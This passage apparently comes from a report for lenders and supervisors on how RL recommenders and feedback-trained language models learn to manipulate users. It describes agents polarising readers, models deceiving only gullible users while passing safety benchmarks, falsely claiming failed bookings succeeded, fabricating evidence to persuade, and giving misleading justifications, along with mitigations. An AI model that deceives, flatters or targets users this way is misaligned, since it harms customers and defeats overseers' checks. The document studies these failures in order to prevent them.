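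Intent, applied to software, means that the system systematically chooses an action because of its effect on some objective. This definition does not imply that the system is conscious, and it excludes accidents, such as a harmful message the agent sent once while exploring. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) repeats one set of conditions for intent: the system has other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from it. The third condition is hard to establish because many RL agents contain no readable prediction of what their actions will do.

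A behavioural test avoids that difficulty. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) compares the policy an agent learned with the policy the same training would have produced if the agent's actions could not affect users' preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the agent is exploiting its influence. A lender could run this test by training two copies of its agent, one on simulated customers who form habits and one on simulated customers who never do. The result would depend on how realistically the simulator represents habits.

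Many definitions of manipulation include covertness, the extent to which people don't realise how a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, often while hiding the influencer's intentions. Asking customers is an unreliable test of covertness because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people may be wrong about how a system works and the question itself can prompt a yes. The designers may not know what strategy a complex model has learned either, and if they don't, their disclosures won't describe it.

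Supervisors care most about harm, but it is the hardest of the four elements to test because it means comparing what happened to the customer with what would have happened otherwise. Incentive is the most useful element for approving an agent. A firm can examine it before exposing any customer to the agent, and Carroll and colleagues expect it to explain a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

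### What agents learned in simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a short horizon reliably prevents influence. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" refers to an algorithm changing the mix of people or behaviour in the data it later receives. For instance, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by making readers' interests more predictable, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

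Their simplest test has the same structure as the habit-forming prompt. One of two actions lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should count only immediate reward and avoid this action. Under standard training, agents almost always avoided it. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many copies of an agent, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. With large populations, the agents often learned to choose the action, because the outer loop selected copies that were already benefiting from it.

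Ordinary Q-learning could also fail without any outer loop. With the discount factor γ set to 0 and random exploration one time in ten, the agent kept choosing the delayed-payoff action 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous action, so it credited today's choice with the benefit of yesterday's.

A bank may have an outer loop without calling it one. If a product team compares versions of a contextual bandit every quarter and keeps the one with the highest revenue, it selects for whatever raised revenue over that quarter, including new customer habits. Carroll and colleagues give the same warning about repeatedly retraining and tuning systems that optimise short-term measures. The horizon that matters for approval is therefore the longest one over which a person or automated process chooses between versions.

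Krueger and colleagues also built a small model of a news site, in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how often they returned. Over 20 trials, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner and changed both the readership and its interests faster. At equal accuracy, they caused more change than ordinary recommenders only when accuracy was above 60%, so weak agents may look safe in an early pilot. Because the model assumes that articles change readers, the experiment shows that selecting for performance can increase the change, but not that real readers behave this way.

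Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a standard Q-learning agent that made 30 recommendations in a row to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. The five kinds of user differed in how likely they were to click on each source. A "strong left" user, for example, clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%. The agent saw only its past recommendations and the user's clicks.

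The agent learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although few of these users clicked on them. It spent the second half showing left-wing articles to users who had become more partisan. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, the kinds of articles they already liked.

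A rough calculation shows why the middle phase increases total clicks. If eight opposing articles raised the strong-left user's click rate from 40% to the 75% limit, the agent would lose about 2.4 clicks during those eight articles and gain about 5.3 over the last fifteen.

The strategy also worked on types of user that were absent from the training data, and it reappeared when the researchers retrained the agent. But a crude rule produced similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then staying with the source that had produced the most reward. The harmful policy therefore had little commercial advantage, so a firm should compare any long-horizon agent with a simple alternative before deciding that it needs the agent.

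*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who gradually adjust their tastes towards what they expect to see. Some tastes make users' choices more predictable, which lets a recommender achieve higher engagement. The researchers compared a long-horizon RL agent with a myopic one, which considers only the next step. They then trained another RL agent whose objective also included how well its recommendations suited the user's original preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. They used the latter to approximate "natural" change.

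| Measure | Myopic | RL | RL with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value under original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value under "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary RL agent achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards one narrow set of tastes. The content it showed them had slightly negative value when measured against their original preferences. The myopic agent shifted users' tastes in the same way, but less.

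Carroll and colleagues describe the penalised agent's loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%, which a product team would notice. They also trained that agent to maximise the sum, so its score of 16.05 shows that the training worked rather than that users were better off. They acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that an RL agent would act on its incentive.

### How far the results apply to borrowers

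A profile-and-polarise strategy would probably be harder for an agent to learn on borrowers than on readers. A news reader might see thirty recommendations in one evening. A lender making one offer a month would need two and a half years to make a customer thirty offers, and far more outside events, such as a new job or a divorce, would obscure the effect of each one. Taking a loan also involves a decision about money and usually an affordability check, whereas clicking on an article is free. An investment app that sends several notifications a day is much closer to the simulations.

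In credit, an agent can also influence customers in a way that the news models don't include, because a loan changes the borrower's finances as well as their mind. A borrower with repayments to meet may need another loan even if their preferences haven't changed. The agent in the earlier refinancing example gained in this way. A firm can measure this kind of change more easily than a change in taste, because its records show balances and repeat loans.

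Evidence from real people supports parts of the mechanism. The Turkish credit-limit trial and the studies of broker notifications, described earlier, found that a firm's actions change how much people borrow or trade. Burr and colleagues describe a 2014 Facebook experiment that influenced users' emotional state by varying the content they saw. Carroll and colleagues add that social media companies have had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower. This is consistent with recommenders having learned to promote such content, though it could also reflect what people chose to post and share.

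People chose the intervention in the trials, so the trials did not test whether an agent would discover it and use it to earn more later. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable preference influence recommenders cause in practice. Sparr deliberately rewarded simulated manipulation and says that his thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), does not aim to prove that such manipulation is happening now. The simulations do show that standard methods can find manipulative strategies when those strategies increase the agent's reward. Whether they would increase it with a particular lender's customers depends on figures like the £2 and the £8, which the lender would have to estimate.

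### Ways to remove the incentive

A causal influence diagram helps to find the incentive. It uses different kinds of box for the agent's decisions, facts about the world and the reward, with arrows showing what affects what. For the lender, one path runs from the daily prompt to the borrowing habit, then to next month's loans and the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat such a path as a warning sign, because an agent that can affect its reward through the customer's habits or opinions could learn to do so.

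If no such path exists and the diagram is correct, the incentive is absent. If a path does exist, the diagram does not show how large the effect is. Whoever draws it must also separate a customer's beliefs from their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues warn that this distinction is often ambiguous. The exercise is still useful in an approval meeting because it takes little effort and the team has to say how each action could change a customer.

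Path-specific objectives go further and remove the path from the agent's calculations. As Carroll and colleagues describe this approach, the designer marks parts of a person's state, such as beliefs or moods, as "delicate" and specifies how they would naturally develop. The agent then optimises as though its actions had no effect on them. In the example, it would value the prompt at £2 every month, as if the habit never formed. Over twelve months, the prompt would be worth £24 and ordinary service £60, so the agent would choose ordinary service however long the horizon.

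The lender needs a credible causal model to know how much of its income comes through the habit. The method also gives the agent no incentive to create or avoid habits, so the agent may still create them as a side effect. If the prompt earned £6 in the first month instead of £2, the agent would send it for the immediate income, and the habit would follow anyway. Krueger and colleagues make the general point that hiding an incentive from a learner does not prohibit the behaviour.

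The firm can instead penalise the agent for shifting the customer's preferences. Charging the agent £3 for every month in which the customer has the habit would remove the incentive at any horizon, because the habit raises monthly income by exactly £3. However, the firm must be able to detect the habit, and if it identifies only half of the cases, it needs to charge £6 a month for each case it detects.

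Carroll and colleagues also tested their penalty using a model of users learned from past interactions, as a real firm would have to. The penalised agent still did far better, scoring 15.52 on the combined measure against the unpenalised agent's 3.36. The learned model estimated the unpenalised agent's score at 7.17, more than double the true figure. It ranked the two agents correctly but greatly understated the problem, so a firm should not use such a model to decide how much influence is acceptable.

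MONA (2025), short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", trains the agent on one step at a time and adds a reviewer's score for how sensible the action looks in the long run. Suppose a savings reminder earns the bank £1 this month and ordinary service earns £5. A reviewer who expects the reminder to help can add 5 points, and the agent will send it. The same reviewer can add nothing to the borrowing prompt, which stays at £2.

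Such a scheme works only if the reviewer scores the action from their own forecast. If scores rise for actions that later brought in revenue, the agent is again being trained on long-term results, through the reviewer's scores. The scheme also can't protect customers from harm the reviewer fails to see. Four points of misplaced approval would put the borrowing prompt ahead, at 6 to 5.

Krueger and colleagues tried a different method, called context swapping, which rotates several agents between separate groups of users. An agent that changes one group has then moved on before the benefit arrives. This largely worked in their simple tests but not in the news model. A bank that rotated agents between customer groups would also have to make sure that no outer loop evaluated them on the pooled result.

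### The problem of choosing a baseline

Measuring how far the agent has changed a customer requires a baseline. Suppose customers start the year with an average card balance of £400 and end it with £900 under the agent. They would have ended it with £700 without any marketing, or £600 with a plain monthly statement. The agent has therefore added £500 compared with the starting balance, £200 compared with no marketing, or £300 compared with the plain statement.

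A penalty for moving away from the no-marketing figure would also punish an agent for helping customers. An agent that helped them bring their balances down to £500 would incur the same penalty as the one that pushed them up to £900, because both balances are £200 from that figure.

Carroll and colleagues list similar choices for recommenders, where the absence of the system could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's service or no platform at all. They show in their 2024 paper that using the customer's original preferences, though apparently simpler, can hold people to preferences they no longer have. A customer who asked for no investment offers while paying off debts might welcome them two years later, but an agent still following the first request would keep withholding them.

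The deeper objection is that a person's earlier and later preferences can conflict, with no neutral standard for choosing between them. In an example from the same paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system turns him into a believer, he will want them constantly. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. An investment app could similarly turn a cautious saver into a keen day trader who is then glad of every notification.

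The mathematics can't determine which version of the customer to trust, because the £2 and £8 that described a borrowing habit could also describe a customer who resents reminders to pay into a pension and later values them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including real-time, original, final and "natural" preferences, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every version of the customer would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. A warning about an avoidable fee would probably pass that test. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

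The objection rules out a purely technical definition of harmful influence, but a firm can still choose a baseline, give its reasons and check whether its conclusions change under another. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would want to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. A lender could similarly ask customers how much they want to borrow over the next year and compare the answer with how much they do borrow. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence, since the agent may have helped to produce it. Customers count some costs, such as late fees and missed rent, as losses both before and after a habit forms, so the lender can track these without deciding whether to rely on customers' earlier or later preferences.

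## Training conversational agents on customer feedback: what experiments found

An agent built on a language model generates its own replies, so training can reinforce a sentence that nobody at the firm has read, such as a reassurance about fees or a reason not to close an account.

Language models are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them whether or not this helps them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite earlier studies that found this tendency. They note that it remained unclear how much of it comes from training on human ratings and how much from the text that models first learn from. Their own experiment tested how training on users' ratings can change a model that starts out behaving well.

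### Ratings that reward harmful replies

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by a second language model, and these users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the rejected ones less likely, and the updated model went into the next round. KTO needs only one rating per reply, so it suits the feedback a firm gets from customers.

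| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | Advice that led the user to go ahead | Leave out the drawbacks |
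| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some in the advice conversations. Within a few rounds, harmful replies were common, and they grew more extreme as training went on. The model's replies vary a little at random, the more indulgent ones earned better ratings, and each round started from what the previous round had favoured. This happened even though nobody had told the model to mislead anyone and KTO does not search for new tactics.

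The booking conversations are the closest to retail banking. Users could not see when the booking tool returned an error, and replies that mentioned the error usually got poor ratings. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to continue without mentioning the error, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York given the weather. A bank's chat agent that sets up payment plans could face the same incentive, because customers rate the conversation before they find out whether the plan has been set up.

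The advice conversations deserve less weight. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic because the simulated users who took the harmful step then had a good experience and reported it in their ratings.

### Harm that reaches only a few users

In those first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Real people seeking help would often prefer a difficult truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population of simulated users. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give those users harmful replies and nearly everyone else good advice.

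The model told the groups apart by their background descriptions, which implied that the 2% were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions did not suggest this. The incentive is the same as with the lender's 500 pressured customers, but here the model also came up with the harmful message.

A model trained on ratings from paid annotators usually has no information about the annotator who will score its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A bank's chat agent, by contrast, may have access to the customer's record and earlier messages as it writes. If the bank then trains it on that customer's rating, the agent can learn which approach works on which kind of person.

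Public safety benchmarks, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language, mostly failed to detect the change. Models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. A likely reason is that the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies. A vendor's good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is still safe after it has learned from a bank's own customers.

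The model's explanations were also unreliable. Williams and colleagues asked a version trained with users of whom 10% were exploitable to write out its reasoning before each reply. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. When asked afterwards, it described its harmful replies as harmless. The researchers acknowledge that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. A caring reason in an agent's log is therefore not sufficient grounds for a compliance team to clear a recommendation.

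### The same kind of reward on a live service

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. By the next day it had removed it for free users, with paying users to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

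OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company admitted in the same statement, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of its other rewards. Tests before release did not catch the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users rated it well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic.

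The A/B tests were a poor check because they relied on users' immediate reactions, which the training had already optimised. They also acted as an outer loop like the one described earlier, in which a company keeps whichever version does best. Willison (2025), citing OpenAI's fuller account, notes that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since launch, so the company had made this kind of choice several times.

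The episode shows that a reward can go wrong in this way outside a laboratory, with real users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the diagnosis is OpenAI's own and the company did not publish a controlled comparison of versions with and without the new reward. The quick withdrawal is not very reassuring, because the update flattered users in general, and they complained publicly within days. If it had flattered only one user in fifty, far fewer people would have complained, and the A/B tests would have looked just as good.

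Customers may not object to manipulation even when it affects them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 people compared manipulative and neutral chatbot replies in eleven scenarios. They readily noticed an overconfident tone or a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness. A smaller group recognised some of the manipulative replies and still accepted or preferred them, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is small and most of its findings are qualitative, but it gives a reason to doubt that customers will give manipulative replies a thumbs-down.

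### Rewards for sales

A firm may reward its agent for sales instead of ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each item, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

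El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the simulated audience chose. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. El and Zou instructed the model to stay true to the source material. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

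| Problem | Llama untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | Qwen untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections: populism | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
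| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |

The rates rose everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by more than a quarter under text feedback. The checks were fairly crude. Any figure missing from the source counted as disinformation, including a death toll given as 80 in a post when the article said at least 78. One flagged sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material.

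The paper's abstract makes the sales result look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning, after which Llama's pitches won 56.3% of head-to-head choices against the untrained model's, and misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from text feedback, after which Llama won 55.9%. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do come from one model and one method.

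The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches among 1,024 products. Each rate is the average of three passes by the checking model. In two passes, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training, so the entire increase comes from the third. Qwen's relative increase was larger, but its trained pitches won barely more than half of the choices, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no extra sales.

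El and Zou obtained better evidence from a second run, in which they gave the simulated shoppers an age, sex, income and education level instead of a life story. Under text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in each of the three passes. Across both runs, misrepresentation in sales rose for every combination of model and method, although four of the eight increases were smaller than the variation between passes. Results for the other harms were less consistent: in the second run, disinformation in elections did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

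El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to paid participants and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 participants who passed attention checks preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 answers (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from the simulation. The statistical test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them. The experiment also does not show that people chose the trained text because of false claims, since the checker found none in most of the pitches.

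### Rewards for changing someone's mind

The sales experiment used a mild form of training on single messages. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models by full trial and error over three-turn arguments and found much larger effects. The study used 1,221 cases tried at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. The model played the prosecutor and argued from a fixed list of evidence. A second model played a juror and reported the probability of guilt after each turn. Any factual claim that was not on the list or in the case background counted as a fabrication.

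Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀

Here μ₀ is the probability of guilt the juror assigns at the start, and μ₃ is the probability they assign after the third turn. Neutral jurors started at 0.5 and stubborn ones at 0.1. Over 100 training steps against stubborn jurors, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion.

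Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited an invented handwritten note and invented surveillance video from a pub. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model used false information in 73% of cases with neutral jurors and in nearly all cases with stubborn ones. In retail finance, the stubborn juror would correspond to a customer who has already said no.

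The behaviour learned in the prosecutor task carried over to other subjects. Wei and colleagues tested the trained models on two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), in which a seller persuades a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both models made substantially more unsupported claims than before training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's count more than doubled, although their training had not covered houses or diets. A bank that tunes an agent to sell insurance and then reuses it to answer questions about savings should therefore test it on savings too.

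Honest persuasion also worked on the jurors. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments and measured how strongly each of 42 tactics was associated with a larger change in belief, controlling for the strength of the case. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest associations, but logical argument also scored well. The reward gave the model no incentive to use logical argument rather than fabrication.

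Some of the fabrications may have been errors. When the researchers asked the models whether particular fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them than earlier versions did. The error rate was even higher when the researchers asked mid-trial, while the model was playing the prosecutor. Asking a sales agent to check its reply before sending it may therefore become less effective as training continues.

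### What the attempted fixes achieved

Firms that tune a supplier's model cannot assume that the supplier will block a harmful reward. When El and Zou tried to tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their election data as unsafe but accepted the sales task.

**Adding safety examples.** Williams and colleagues mixed public datasets of harmless and harmful replies into every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, which would have given anyone approving the model on those scores unjustified confidence in it.

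The same researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. They tried a plain question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point scale with a low cut-off, and a version that treated the rejected replies as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and their benefits did not add up when they were combined.

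In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to reject. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A bank's filter might similarly catch "there is no fee" and let through "most people don't find the fee a problem". Training would then favour replies like the second.

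**Instructions and good examples.** Wei and colleagues defined 31 permitted tactics and 11 banned ones in their prosecutor's instructions. Before any further training, these definitions reduced the banned tactics per case by 6% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 14% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on 614 clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 45% and 16%. Much of this benefit disappeared once the researchers trained the models on belief change alone. The models sometimes correctly identified the banned tactics in their written reasoning, then used them in the argument that followed.

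The most effective change Wei and colleagues made was to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each banned tactic that a judge model found in the argument. A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three banned tactics cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 training steps with the instructions and the penalty, the models used 57% and 55% fewer banned tactics. When the models also started from the GPT-5.4-mini examples, the reductions were 72% and 60.5%. A larger model with 14 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

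The penalty made the models less persuasive. When the reward was belief change alone, the average belief shift grew during training by about 76% in the 4-billion-parameter model and 132% in the 8-billion-parameter model. With the instructions and the penalty, it grew by 27% and 26%. With the good examples added, it grew by 31% and 49%. A sales team would see that difference in its conversion figures and might ask for a smaller penalty.

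Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of fact. One possible reason is that the penalty depends only on whether a tactic appears, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence receives no further penalty for inventing five more. A firm copying the method could penalise each false claim instead.

A lender would need its own list of banned tactics, because Wei and colleagues classify time pressure and claims of scarcity as permitted. Their penalty would therefore not discourage an agent from using a countdown clock. The same judge set the penalty and measured the improvement, so the results could overlook tactics that the judge tends to miss. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, but they checked only 30 arguments.

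**Teaching the model to recognise false claims.** Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many banned tactics as before, because it was still rewarded for changing the juror's mind by any means.

**Rewarding accurate beliefs.** Abdulhai and colleagues worked on the house-viewing task and penalised the seller for what the buyer ended up believing. The house has up to five known features, such as a garage or a garden. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth before and after the conversation:

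(total error after − total error before) ÷ number of messages from the seller

A misleading omission can therefore count against the seller as much as a false statement. In a test with 20 people rating 60 conversations, this measure matched their judgements of deception better than four alternative measures. The table gives the measure on a scale from 0 to 1, beside the seller's success at the task.

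| Version of the seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by KTO for task reward alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained by RL to reduce deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception without a significant sacrifice in performance. However, the least deceptive version's task reward was a quarter lower than the standard model's, which a business would probably consider significant. The version trained only to do well at the task had the same reward, 0.40, so the training process may account for some or all of the loss. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations roughly halved belief misalignment with almost no loss of performance. Telling a model to be truthful had mixed results. Gemma-2-27B scored 0.33 with the instruction and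 0.48 without it, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75 with it and 0.67 without.

This approach could suit loans, because a lender knows the true monthly repayment, fees and term and can ask customers what they think these are. But a borrower who answers correctly may still have been pressured into signing, for example by an agent that repeatedly exploited her fear of missing a holiday.

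### How far the findings apply to a bank's customers

None of the training experiments used real customers, and some of the simulated people were unrealistic. El and Zou's simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Wei and colleagues told their jurors that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made fabrication unusually effective. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to spot and punish false claims. But customers have little reason to doubt what their own bank says about its fees, and most would give a rating before their first statement arrived.

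Williams and colleagues argue that their result holds even if only a small minority of real users behave like the simulated ones. That is plausible for a bank with millions of customers. However, real ratings are patchier than simulated ones, and it may be harder to tell from real customer records who is easily led, so a bank's agent might need far more conversations to learn the same targeting. A study with human raters supports part of the mechanism. Wen and others, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

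The models in these experiments were also small. Most had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The problem remained when researchers tried larger ones. Williams and colleagues found it in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues found it in a 14-billion-parameter model. The GPT-4o episode involved a leading commercial model of its time. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, used misaligned tactics to negotiate better prices from suppliers, but that test did not involve training on customers' responses.

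The conversations were also short, with one to three turns in the main experiments. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding results over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a chat agent would learn to build a borrowing habit in customers over several months.

No experiment involved a financial product, a regulated sales process or staff who could step in. The booking, sales and house-viewing tasks are the nearest equivalents, and in all three a false statement could earn reward before anyone checked it. A lender can test whether its own reward has the same weakness with fairly little computing time. One of El and Zou's training runs took an hour or two on a single specialised processor, and all their experiments together took about 75 hours of processor time. It would be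 harder to simulate customers who respond to a fee or a refusal as the lender's own customers do.

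## Preventing feedback loops that disadvantage groups of customers

An agent can treat an ethnic minority, women or older people worse than other customers even if its data contain no field for ethnicity, sex or age. It may use other variables that correlate with these traits, or charge more to people who rarely shop around. It may also refuse a group on little evidence, and more training does not correct this mistake because the refusals prevent the agent from collecting the outcomes that would reveal it.

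### Variables that stand in for a protected characteristic

Equality law protects characteristics such as ethnicity, sex, age and disability. Engineers call a variable that stands in for one of these characteristics a proxy, which is different from the reward proxies described earlier.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,600 belong to an ethnic minority. One district has 700 of these minority customers and 300 others. If the agent learns to add £40 to premiums in that district, minority customers pay an average of £17.50 extra, while other customers pay an average of £1.43 extra. Deleting ethnicity from the data would not change this, as with the vulnerability field in the earlier lending example. Deleting the district might not help much either, if the agent can infer it from a customer's employer and usual garage. The insurer would also need some ethnicity data to detect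 the gap.

The district may have more car thefts, in which case part of the £40 reflects cost. Most of the British evidence is similarly ambiguous. In 2022, Citizens Advice found that people of colour were paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people, which led to the research in the Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Potential bias in firms' use of consumer data*. The Panel, which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, found anecdotal evidence of ethnic bias in access, prices and service. It found no concrete evidence that algorithms were the direct cause, but it attributed this to the opacity of firms' data use, so the lack of proof is not very reassuring.

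### Prices set by reluctance to switch

Suppose each customer costs a lender £200 a year, including funding and likely defaults. The lender's agent has learned to charge £300 to people who compare prices and £380 to people who don't. If 30% of one group and 60% of another don't compare prices, the first group pays £324 on average and the second pays £348, a gap of £24, even though both groups cost the lender the same.

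Lenders can reasonably object that some customers cost more to serve. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) points out that the cost of providing credit or insurance varies, and that most authors would not call the resulting price differences price discrimination. This justifies a difference in the £200, but not the £80 between the two prices, because reluctance to switch doesn't make a borrower more costly to serve or more likely to default.

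*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) turns this distinction into a rule. Among customers who cost the same to serve, the distribution of prices must not depend on the protected characteristic, even if that characteristic correlates with willingness to pay. The lender above breaks this rule. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) instead caps the difference between two groups' average prices. A £25 cap would allow that lender's prices but could prohibit another lender's price differences that were due only to cost. Comparing customers with similar costs is the better test, provided the lender can estimate cost reliably for both groups.

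Pricing by sensitivity can leave poorer customers paying less if they shop around more. The FCA accepted in *Fair Pricing in Financial Services* (2019) that charging by price sensitivity alone, or charging existing customers more than new ones, is not always unfair. But a firm can use sludge to make customers reluctant to leave, then charge them more because of that reluctance. The CMA's *Loyalty penalty update* refers to earlier evidence of businesses doing this, and using automatic renewals, to get customers to overpay. An agent that controls both the cancellation process and the renewal price could learn to do the same.

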